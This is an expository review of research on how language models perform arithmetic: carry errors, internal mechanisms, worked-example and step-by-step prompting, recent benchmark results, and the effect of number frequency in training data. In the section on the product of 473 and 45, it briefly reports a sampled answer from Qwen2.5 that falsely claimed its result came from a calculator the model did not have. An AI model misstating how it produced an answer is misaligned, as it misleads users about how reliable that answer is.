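| Length in digits | Constant error rate per digit (%) | Accumulating error (%) |
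|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | almost 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 98 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |

With accumulating error, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster. This formula described most of the eight tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where errors were erratic. It worked again when the prompt specified a digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without such instructions, the model uses different methods for inputs of different lengths.

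There is some evidence of such switching in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b. Sun and colleagues traced which attention heads it relied on when adding numbers of different lengths. It used noticeably different sets of heads for two numbers of equal length, for sums with a one-digit number, and for the remaining combinations.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Neither formula explains why borderline carries go wrong. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Shape of Addition*, based on a quantity they call the carry potential. For the first digit of 2847 + 5156, the carry potential is the sum of what follows that digit in each number, 847 + 156 = 1003, divided by 1,000. Rounding the result, 1.003, down gives the carry, 1.

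Wen and colleagues propose that a model forms a noisy estimate of this potential and then rounds it down. Because 1.003 is so close to 1, even a small underestimate can round down to 0, which loses the carry and produces a first digit of 7. In 2847 + 5676 = 8523, the potential is 1.523, so a small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were most frequent when the carry potential was near a whole number and least frequent when it was about halfway between two. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry into the first digit of 2847 + 5156 about 48% of the time and almost never in the other sum. These figures are only illustrative, because the noise may well differ for shorter sums.

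For sums of two numbers, this account covers exactly the cases that Bie and colleagues call close carries. A column total of 9 or 10 puts the potential between 0.9 and 1.1. If this account is right, close carries should differ in difficulty, since a potential of 1.003 is much riskier than one of 1.09. But the formula (1 − p)^n does not distinguish between them.

One-column lookahead also predicts that errors should occur only when the two digits in the next column add up to 9 before any carry is added. If they add up to 10, that column alone shows a carry, even though the potential may be barely above 1. Bie and colleagues put both cases into the same category, so their results do not show which explanation is better.

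Wen and colleagues also looked for the weak step inside Qwen3-4B by training small classifiers to read two quantities from the model's activations, the digit sum of the current column and the incoming carry. The answer digit calculated from these estimates was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model's information about the column was therefore more reliable than that about the carry.

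How models use this information is less certain. When Wen and colleagues pushed the final-layer activations in the direction of a larger carry, the model's preferred digit changed from 4 to 5, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. Dalton ran a stricter test on Olmo-3 7B, trying to flip a single carry so that only the digit depending on it would change. Classifiers could detect the carries in the activations, but one method of flipping them gave the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 cases, and another never did. Either the model spreads the carry over many parts of its computation or these methods were applied in the wrong places.

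### Inside short sums

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the calculation in more detail for problems whose answer is a single token. The study tested four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without demonstrations. The researchers compared each model's activations on different problems and swapped individual activations between them to see which ones affected the answer.

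About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the models' correct answers. Each neuron acts as a partial rule. One in Llama 3, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely, so when the answer is 158, it favours the other numbers in the range too. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this sort. They call the models' method a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

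For 48 + 76, one such rule might favour answers in the 120s and another might favour answers that end in 4. Together the rules give 124 more support than any other number, although no single rule identifies it. If one rule is missing or too weak, the model may give a different number, which will probably share some features with the right one.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the numbers inside GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as positions on several dials, together with a rough measure of size. The dials repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 48 and 76 on the ten-position dial, start with their positions, 8 and 6. Adding these gives 14, which is position 4, so the answer ends in 4. On the 100-position dial, the sum is at position 24. If the rough size is somewhat above 100, the answer must be 124.

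The researchers replaced the models' activations for a number with values calculated from this description. This worked almost as well as inserting the real activations, which is good evidence that the models use something like these dials for addition. The description was less complete for some other operations, such as multiplying by 1.5.

On all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J could therefore add, despite its near-zero result in Razeghi and colleagues' zero-shot test.

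The dials and heuristics accounts may be closer than Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest when they present their dials as a definite algorithm rather than a collection of heuristics. A neuron that reads the ten-position dial would respond to every answer ending in a particular digit, so it would look like a heuristic to anyone who saw only its responses.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) finds that models store each digit of a number separately. There is also evidence that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they write all three digits as a single token. If so, a carry has to pass from one circuit to another, which would explain why an answer such as 7003 can be wrong in one digit and right in all the others.

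None of these findings explains misaligned digits, because they mostly concern numbers that fit into one token, where the model doesn't have to track digit positions. Nikankin and colleagues also traced only problems that the models answered correctly, so any link between the rules and particular mistakes is an inference.

### Errors in products

Multiplication produces a different pattern. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day, in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from two one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Each prompt was just the expression and an equals sign. The models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for working.

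| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

These scores include many easy problems, since more than half of the products had factors of at most two digits. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B scored 26.5% and Gemma 4 E2B scored 2.6%. Because the prompt was so bare, some failures may also have occurred because the model did not attempt the multiplication. This is unlikely to explain many of Qwen3.5-2B's failures, since its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

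When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, as the last column of the table shows. Random errors would preserve parity only about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. For 48 × 76 = 3648, for example, the model would be much more likely to write 3628 or 3668 than 3638.

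Bolton and colleagues connect this pattern to the periodic representations. If a model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, as it might with a representation that has a period of two, its errors will tend to be two, four, six or eight away from the right digit. The pattern does not hold for multiplication in all language models, because the Gemma and Llama models don't show it. The researchers suggest that these models may have been too inaccurate for it to appear.

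The noisy carry estimate did not explain the errors in products of two-digit numbers. Its best-fitting curve described Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line. This is probably because the model has to add several partial products, which can create large carries. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column passes on 17, while a column in a sum of two numbers passes on at most 1. Carries still mattered, since accuracy was generally lower for products that needed more of them. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, as in addition.

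### Recent accuracy without written working

The most recent answer-only scores for sums come from Dalton's November 2026 study of Olmo-3 7B, which used 128 sums each for two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The final version of the model answered 86.9% correctly when asked for only the answer, and 93.1% when it could write out its working first.

These percentages somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because they cover only the 291 sums on which it finished its response under both prompts. About half of the six-digit sums are missing because the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. Across both prompts, accuracy was at least 97.7% for two-digit numbers but only 72.8% for six-digit ones.

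The selection of sums also affects comparisons between versions of the model. Training after the first stage of instruction tuning, including reinforcement learning, hardly changed the model's ability to answer at once. On the 290 sums that the versions before and after this training both finished, the scores were 86.6% and 86.9%. Across all the sums each version finished, the earlier one scored 79.1% with the answer alone, nearly eight points lower than the later one, because it had finished almost all of the sums, including the hard ones.

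Larger models may well do better, but there is less evidence about their direct answers. Ni's scores for recent large models cover fractions and comparisons as well as sums. The large models in *AI-rithmetic* all date from 2025 or earlier.

Dalton's results also suggest that a long chain of carries does not always make a sum hard. Sums in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100% across the three versions tested. Many of them may be easy to recognise, since the test included sums such as 9999 + 1. The hardest sums looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not, with accuracies of 65.6% to 73.8%.

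## Demonstrations that show the written working

A model that answers immediately has to compute every carry before it writes the first digit. Written working removes this difficulty, and a demonstration can show what the working should look like.

The demonstration "387 + 456 = 843" gives only two numbers and a result. It indicates that the task is addition and that the answer is a bare number, but it doesn't show where the 8 comes from. It also invites the model to write its own answer straight after the equals sign, which leaves no room for intermediate steps. A demonstration with written working could read:

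> Add 387 and 456.
> Ones: 7 + 6 = 13. Write 3, carry 1.
> Tens: 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. Write 4, carry 1.
> Hundreds: 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Write 8, carry 0.
> The digits from left to right are 8, 4 and 3, so the answer is 843.

A model that imitates this working adds at most two digits and a carry at each step. The carry is written in the text, where the model can read it, and the model produces the leading digit last instead of first. The working also gets longer as the numbers do, so a six-digit sum gets six lines. For a product such as 48 × 76, the demonstration would list the partial products 2,800, 240, 560 and 48 and then add them to get 3,648.

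Such a demonstration could help because it contains information about the procedure and because it leads the model to write steps before answering. Writing steps could raise accuracy even in a model that can already add in columns and learns nothing from the example.

The single worked sum above also doesn't show how to handle a carry out of the last column or numbers of different lengths. A model has to get these rules from its training or from other demonstrations.

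### GPT-3 on sums of up to 30 digits

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of such prompts in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*. They gave an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 four demonstrations and then asked for sums of up to 30 digits. The demonstrations without working used numbers of two to five digits, so most of the test sums were far longer than anything in the prompt. They also put spaces between the digits, which kept the tokenizer from grouping several digits into one token.

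The researchers compared several kinds of demonstration. The simplest gave only the answer. A version with fine steps split both numbers into digits, added one column at a time, stated the carry and the digit to write, and joined that digit to the result so far. A version with coarse steps left out the instructions for working out the carry and joining the digits. Another version used the fine steps but put a letter in front of each digit to mark its position, so that "2 2 2" became "A 2 B 2 C 2".

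Coarse steps raised accuracy on short sums, and fine steps raised it more, on both short and long sums. Position markers improved accuracy further. But none of these prompts solved addition completely, and the difficulty was with sums longer than those in the demonstrations.

To find out why, Qian and colleagues let GPT-3 hand the individual operations to small programs. When the model wrote a request to add 1 and 5, for example, a program returned the result and the carry. Accuracy on long sums was much better but still fell as the numbers grew. The programs calculated correctly, so the remaining errors had to come from the model passing them the wrong digits.

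A copying test supports this diagnosis. With demonstrations, GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but when all the digits were the same, it became unreliable beyond about 30 digits. Qian and colleagues suggest that the model finds its place by matching the last few digits it has copied, which is hard in a long row of 2s because every position looks the same.

In column addition, the model must find the next pair of digits at every step. The working in a demonstration shows which digits to add, but the model does not see them lined up in columns as a human reader does. The misaligned answers that later models give to long sums may have a related cause.

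Another of their experiments shows that a model can learn the steps without learning when to stop. They trained T5, a much smaller model from Google, on worked sums of one to five digits in which every digit carried a marker. It solved all the test sums of up to five digits and none of those with six to ten. In one six-digit example, it added five columns, skipped the last one and wrote the result. This was training rather than prompting, but the examples in a prompt with only short sums are ambiguous in the same way. They fit both the rule "continue until the digits run out" and the rule "stop after five columns at most".

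Only one method, which Qian and colleagues call a tutor, stayed at 100% for all the lengths tested. The model writes a series of actions, such as moving a cursor one place to the left, checking whether the number has ended, and calling for an addition. The cursor tracks the position in the number, and a program adds the digits. GPT-3 needed 15 examples to learn this. The demonstrations succeeded in getting the model to follow a procedure far beyond the length shown, but the model itself no longer did any arithmetic.

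### Asking for steps without showing them

A prompt can also make a model write its working without demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question. They tested the same instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems that also take several steps.

Their method used two prompts. The first got the model to write out its working. The second repeated the question and the working, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would give a number as its answer. The ordinary zero-shot prompt ended with a similar cue.

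| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer cue | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Two demonstrations, answers only | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two demonstrations with working | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight demonstrations with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Two answer-only demonstrations nearly doubled the score on MultiArith, and six more added almost nothing. Asking the model for steps helped far more. On both tests, it gave about four fifths of the improvement that eight worked demonstrations gave over the plain question. Most of the benefit of worked demonstrations therefore came from getting this model to write steps at all.

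The request probably did more than fix the form of the answer. With the plain question and the answer cue, the model solved 74.6% of the problems in SingleEq, an easier set that doesn't need several steps of calculation, so it must have given readable answers to at least that many. Unless the wording of MultiArith problems made missing or unreadable answers far more common, its low score there (17.7%) came mostly from wrong answers. On SingleEq, where there is little to write down, the request raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, and on a similar set called AddSub it lowered accuracy slightly.

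The phrase also worked on PaLM, a base model from Google with 540 billion parameters. It raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, compared with 56.9% for worked demonstrations. When researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, PaLM scored 70.1% with the phrase alone and 74.4% with worked demonstrations. Voting cut the advantage of the demonstrations from about 14 points to about 4, which suggests that the demonstrations mainly made PaLM more consistent at something it could already do.

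Worked demonstrations still had an advantage, but Kojima and colleagues found them less effective when they showed a different type of question from the one in the test. The same short phrase could be used for every task.

### The product of 473 and 45

Asking for steps may be unnecessary if the model writes them anyway. Baptista and colleagues asked the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to calculate 473 × 45. Without any context, it set out a long multiplication. It correctly found 473 × 5 = 2,365 and 473 × 40 = 18,920, but then added them to get 21,385 instead of 21,285. The hundreds digit is one too large, as if the tens column had produced a carry, although that column totals only 8.

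The researchers then put a page of context before the question. It named four skills: extracting the digits of a number, counting the items in a list, multiplying single digits, and adding several numbers one after another. It also included the whole multiplication table and ended with a worked example, 184 × 67, that used the skills by name.

With this context, the model split 473 into 400, 70 and 3, and 45 into 40 and 5. It wrote the six partial products 16,000, 2,000, 2,800, 350, 120 and 15, then added them one at a time, getting 18,000, 20,800, 21,150, 21,270 and finally the correct 21,285. The model had already done both multiplications correctly without this context, so the improvement came from replacing one awkward addition with five easier ones.

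The appendix that describes this experiment announces six pairs of numbers but gives results for five. All of them come from greedy decoding.

| Product | Correct answer | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 × 45 | 21,285 | 21,385 | 21,285 |
| 299 × 89 | 26,611 | 26,911 | 26,611 |
| 378 × 64 | 24,192 | 24,072 | 24,192 |
| 952 × 76 | 72,352 | 72,352 | 72,352 |
| 874 × 25 | 21,850 | 21,850 | 6,128 |

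The context raised the score from two to four out of five. Three answers improved and one got worse, which could easily happen by chance. The experiment also can't show whether the list of skills or the worked example caused the improvement, because the prompt always contained both.

The new error differs in kind from the old ones. Without context, the wrong answers were off by 300 at most, but with context, the answer to 874 × 25 was less than a third of the true value. The six partial products in that case all end in 0, so an ordinary slip in adding them cannot explain the final 8. A longer procedure gives the model more chances to make mistakes, and here it may have carried over a number from the example, where the last partial product is 28.

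For 378 × 64, greedy decoding without context gave a wrong answer, but sampling without context at a moderate temperature gave the right one in four out of five attempts. With context, all five were right. The one wrong sample had no working and included a false claim that its result, 24,048, came from a calculator, which the model did not have.

When a model makes a mistake in the last line of its working, its final answer usually repeats it. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this in instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with one to two billion parameters. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, altered the written working, and had the model supply only the final answer. When a wrong number replaced the answer throughout otherwise correct working, accuracy fell to 8% or less for all three models. Qwen and Llama gave that wrong number more than 90% of the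 time, and Gemma gave it 57% of the time.

These models could make some use of the earlier steps. When Liu cut the working off before the answer appeared, Qwen still solved 40% of the problems, compared with 11% when it had no working. For Llama the figures were 18% and 2%, and for Gemma 6% and 1%. But when a number stood in the place of the answer, the models copied it, even if they could have worked out a different one. Models with seven or eight billion parameters were more selective about what they copied. The experiment tested only the last step, so it does not show that the models fail to calculate while they write the working.

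### Whether worked examples still help

Most of these experiments used models that had little training on step-by-step solutions by later standards. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined whether worked demonstrations still improve newer models that write steps on request. They tested instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box.

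Demonstrations at first appeared to help on GSM8K because the scoring program took the last number in each response and misjudged many of the boxed answers that models gave without demonstrations. When the researchers changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones. That comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. With the corrected scoring applied throughout, eight demonstrations still did about the same as none, or worse. Across several methods for choosing the demonstrations, the best gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and nearly all the prompts with demonstrations did worse on MATH.

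The researchers also blanked out parts of the demonstrations while using the original scoring. Removing the questions lowered accuracy somewhat, and removing the working lowered it more. Demonstrations that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped a little, but fully blanked ones were no better than the zero-shot prompt. The original scoring penalised answers for their form, so these results fit the researchers' conclusion that worked examples mainly show these models how to present the result.

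They argue that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. In most cases, replacing half of the text in them with "XXX" did little harm, especially to the largest Qwen2.5 model. The models' attention to that part of the prompt was also weak. But in one of their own checks, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight, and only 91 problems were in both sets. The demonstrations changed which problems the model solved, though the total was almost the same. Any change to a prompt might do this, so the result doesn't show that the model learned from the examples, but it did not simply disregard them.

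Several findings limit this conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that examples clearly helped weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the first Qwen-7B. These gains appeared under the corrected scoring, so the examples must have improved more than the form of the answer. Demonstrations with solutions written by stronger models also worked better than ordinary ones. In a few settings they beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of them on MATH.

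*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that demonstrations with longer reasoning generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, although the effect varied by model. Yandex's base model scored 91.1% with five extended demonstrations. Part of this benefit may again come from better-formed answers, since base models often produce unusable ones.

Yandex found that demonstrations could worsen a base model's performance on harder problems by limiting how long it reasoned, so the team left them out. Without demonstrations, Yandex's model solved 96.7% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult American school competition, in at least one of 32 attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B base model did equally well. This measure is lenient. Yandex had given its model a final stage of training on long reasoning, so the model had probably already learned what a demonstration would otherwise have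 to show. The base versions of GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without demonstrations.

The kind of task also matters. GSM8K and MATH call for reasoning that recent models have been trained on extensively, and their demonstrations show solutions to other problems rather than a fixed procedure for calculating. The results of Cheng and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about whether a demonstration of column addition helps with a 100-digit sum, and weaker still about unfamiliar operations, such as the base-9 addition that GPT-4 learned gradually from worked demonstrations. Worked examples seem likely to help mainly where a model lacks a reliable procedure of its own.

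### Current models with extended reasoning

The leading models of late 2026 have such a procedure for ordinary long arithmetic. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models on 220 problems without demonstrations. The sums had numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products had factors of 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits, with 20 problems of each size. The models had to give the exact integer in a box. The three strongest models and the five open-weight models from other developers ran with high reasoning effort and could use up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning.

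| Correct answers | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) | Total (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 |
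| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The top three models made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits or on any of the products, including those of two 20-digit numbers. They began to make errors on 300-digit sums. GPT-3 had got most two-digit products wrong even after 50 demonstrations. With only 20 problems of each size, a perfect score at one size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. A gap of one or two problems between models, or between 300 and 1,000 digits, could easily be due to chance.

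Mohsenvand does not say whether the models could use tools, but lists none in the settings and contrasts the paper's method with handing the calculation to an outside program. The errors also suggest that the models worked in text, since a program would add two 300-digit numbers correctly. The errors don't prove this, because a model can miscopy numbers into or out of a program.

The scores count both completed wrong answers and replies that ran out of tokens as errors. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete replies that stayed well within the token limit. They differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits but had the same form as correct answers. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, eight of them on the longest sums. It finished 12 of the thousand-digit sums and got nine of those right. Most of the open-weight models also failed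 mainly by running out of tokens, although 46 of Gemma 4 31B's 64 errors were completed wrong answers.

Length is a problem in itself because the token limit leaves little room for written working. For a sum of 1,000 digits, the limit allows about 33 tokens per column, and the model must also write out the result. A line such as "Tens: 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. Write 4, carry 1." takes roughly 20 tokens. A model that follows the schoolbook procedure has just enough room to finish, but not to check its work or start again. The low scores on the longest sums therefore do not show that these models would fail with a higher limit.

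The improvement is large compared with the 2025 models in *AI-rithmetic*, whose accuracy fell well below 100% on sums of up to 100 digits. It has at least two possible sources. The earlier prompt demanded just the answer while the later one let the models reason at length, and the two studies tested different models. Comparing the studies therefore cannot show how much each change contributed.

The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without written working and only 3 with it. In all 217 of its failures with working, it ran out of tokens. A model that small seems to gain nothing from more room for working if it can't keep to a procedure.

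Mohsenvand nevertheless got this model to answer all 220 problems by changing both its training and its input. The numbers stand on a grid, and an ordinary program gives the model a picture of three cells at a time, for example two digits and a carry. The model outputs the new digit, the new carry if there is one, and in most procedures the next operation. The program writes these down and moves on. Across addition, multiplication and the other operations, only 2,446 different pictures can occur.

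Demonstrations did not teach the model these steps. Before the additional training, it got 12 of the 2,446 views right, and all 12 required only copying a digit. With eight solved views in the prompt, it got at most 158 of the other 2,380 right. The views are pictures with unfamiliar operation codes, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the model can add single digits in text. After training on the complete list, with adjustments that added 1.2% to the model's parameter count, it got every view right.

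In *Sketchpad*, a program controls the movement and the model adds the digits. This is almost the reverse of the tutor that worked for GPT-3, in which the model chose where to move and a program did the adding. Both designs reached 100% in their tests, and both keep track of the position outside the model.

Each step depends only on the view, so checking all 2,446 views is enough to show that the model will handle its part of a sum of any length correctly. Mohsenvand proved this with the proof checker Lean, assuming that the surrounding program is correct. The paper also proves that no finite set of tests can give the same assurance when a step may depend on all the earlier ones, as it does in ordinary written working. The proof constructs a model in which a small disturbance grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, the disturbance can be set so that the model passes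 them all but fails on a longer problem. This model is artificial, and the proof does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other real model fails in this way.

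## How often the numbers occur in the training text

A model may multiply by 24 more reliably than by 23 because 24 appears more often in its training text. This is a different kind of difficulty from that of sums that are long or have borderline carries.

Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J multiplies more accurately when the numbers appear more often in its training text. They argue that a model which had learned to multiply would be about equally accurate with common and rare numbers, because the procedure is the same for both. They conclude that GPT-J has not fully learned to multiply, and that its right answers depend partly on its training on those particular numbers.

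If a model can multiply, how often a number occurs in the training text should not affect its accuracy, provided that common and rare numbers are equally easy to calculate with. Even someone who has mastered long multiplication makes fewer mistakes with 10 × 37 than with 89 × 37.

### Counting numbers in the Pile

GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 sources. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits occurred in it. They also counted how often the terms of a question occurred within five words of each other. For 23 × 18 = 414, they counted how often 23 occurred, how often it occurred near 18, and how often it occurred near 414.

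The performance gap compares the two ends of the ranking by frequency:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

When the ranking uses only the first number, each number's score is GPT-J's average accuracy on all the questions that begin with it. The score for 23, for example, covers the questions from 23 × 1 to 23 × 50. The 5,000 questions contain about 100 different first numbers, so each tenth of the ranking has about ten numbers and 500 questions. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile.

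| GPT-J-6B, gap in percentage points by number of demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, ranked by first number | 18.0 | 77.6 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| Multiplication, by both numbers together | 20.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Multiplication, by first number with answer | 30.8 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Addition, by first number | 8.4 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
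| Addition, by both numbers together | 6.9 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| Addition, by first number with answer | 8.0 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication written as #, by first number | n/a | 14.1 | 20.9 | 31.3 | 39.6 |
| Addition written as #, by first number | n/a | 18.1 | 24.8 | 31.0 | 38.5 |

With two demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 points higher for problems that began with the most common numbers than for those that began with the least common. It must therefore have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second, a difference that cannot be seen in its average of 35.9%. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points.

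Two smaller models trained on the Pile, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, were less accurate overall, and their correct answers were also concentrated on the more frequent numbers.

### Which questions the demonstrations helped

With some exceptions, the gaps grew as more demonstrations were added to the prompt. Razeghi and colleagues take this as a further sign that patterns in the training text guide the model's answers. The growth is clearest for the hidden operations and some time conversions. For converting hours to minutes, for example, the gap rose from 58.0 points with two demonstrations to 80.1 with 16 when numbers were ranked by how often they occur with their unit.

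But the gap between scores on common and rare numbers can widen even if demonstrations do nothing special for common numbers. Suppose a model calculates correctly 95% of the time with common numbers and 20% of the time with rare ones, but gives a readable attempt in only 2% of its responses to each kind of question. It scores 1.9% and 0.4%, a gap of 1.5 points. If demonstrations raise readable attempts to 100% without changing how well the model calculates, both scores increase 50-fold, to 95% and 20%, and the gap grows to 75 points.

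We would therefore expect the gap to widen if demonstrations mainly get the model to attempt the task in a readable form. Most of the gain in points comes on questions whose answers the model could already calculate.

Low accuracy also limits the gap. Without demonstrations, GPT-J got one question in 100 right in most of the time conversions, so the gap could not exceed ten points. In four of these tests, the gap was exactly ten points when the ranking included the answer, which means the single correct answer fell in the most frequent tenth.

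GPT-J was apparently more likely to attempt a zero-shot addition when the first number was common. If it had been equally unlikely to attempt every sum, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers would have shrunk in proportion to overall accuracy, from 16.8 points to about 0.3, but it was 8.4 points. About a tenth of the first numbers must have supplied more than half of the correct answers. Lucky matches with small answers may have contributed, but the result suggests that frequency affects whether a model attempts a sum as well as how it calculates.

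Ordinary addition with demonstrations is another partial exception. Average accuracy was almost the same with two demonstrations as with 16, but when the ranking used both numbers, the gap between common and rare sums rose from 21.7 points with two demonstrations to 27.3 with 16. If GPT-J already solved nearly all of the most common sums with two demonstrations, adding more must have made it somewhat worse at the rare ones.

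The conversion results are noisy because they compare groups of only ten questions, a tenth of the 100. The gap for weeks to days fell from 70.6 to 22.1 points between eight and 16 demonstrations, while average accuracy barely changed.

Converting decades to years was the clearest exception to the frequency effect. The gap was 38.8 points with two demonstrations, 2.9 with four and zero with eight. Frequency should not affect a model that has found the rule of adding a zero, but any model that answers everything correctly has no gap, whatever its method. Razeghi and colleagues therefore say that a gap of zero may be necessary to claim that a model reasons, but is probably not sufficient. They also say that they may have counted the wrong terms for this task.

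### Common numbers are also easier numbers

Small and round numbers tend to be common in ordinary text, and they are also easier to multiply. An invented example shows how large an effect this could have. The first number runs from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50. A model solves 95% of the problems in which either number is 10 or less and 15% of the others, regardless of how often the numbers occur in its training text. If the ten most common first numbers are 1 to 10, the model scores 95% on that tenth and 31% on every other tenth. Its average is about 37%, close to GPT-J's, and the gap between the most common tenth and any other is 64 points.

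Much of GPT-J's gap in multiplication could therefore come from the difficulty of the problems. The largest gap, 89.9 points, is especially hard to interpret because its frequency ranking includes the answer, and large products are rare in print and also require more calculation.

Comparing 23 with 24 gives better evidence that frequency affects accuracy. The two numbers are almost equal in size, but with two demonstrations, GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24, which is more common, than by 23. But each score covers only 50 different products, and Razeghi and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration. They say they are not making a causal claim.

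The same confusion of size with frequency arises in word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* reported that models did worse on its altered problems than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals. When they retested 20 of the models, only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

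They then scored each problem for the size of its numbers by adding the numbers' base-10 logarithms. A problem containing 48 and 76 scores about 3.6. Taking this score into account removed half of the remaining significant results. Długosz and colleagues chose the score because large numbers have more digits and are probably rarer in training data. It therefore cannot separate these two explanations for why larger numbers are harder, which the GPT-J results also leave open.

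A controlled comparison would match sums of common numbers with sums of rare ones. The matched sums would need the same number of digits, the same carries, answers of similar size, the same division into tokens and the same demonstrations before them. Dalton built matched sums with equal results and carry patterns, but did so to look for memorised equations.

Changing the training text would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the full text and another on the same text with most of the passages containing 24 removed. If only the first copy did better on 24 × 37 than on 23 × 37, frequency would be the cause.

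*Nothing from Something* (2026) goes further by training models on arithmetic problems that never contain zero and then testing them on problems that do. Some of the models first learn language from text filtered to exclude any mention of numbers or arithmetic symbols, because ordinary text would have introduced them to zero. Arithmetic text was much less predictable for these models than for models trained on unfiltered text, which indicates that the filter worked.

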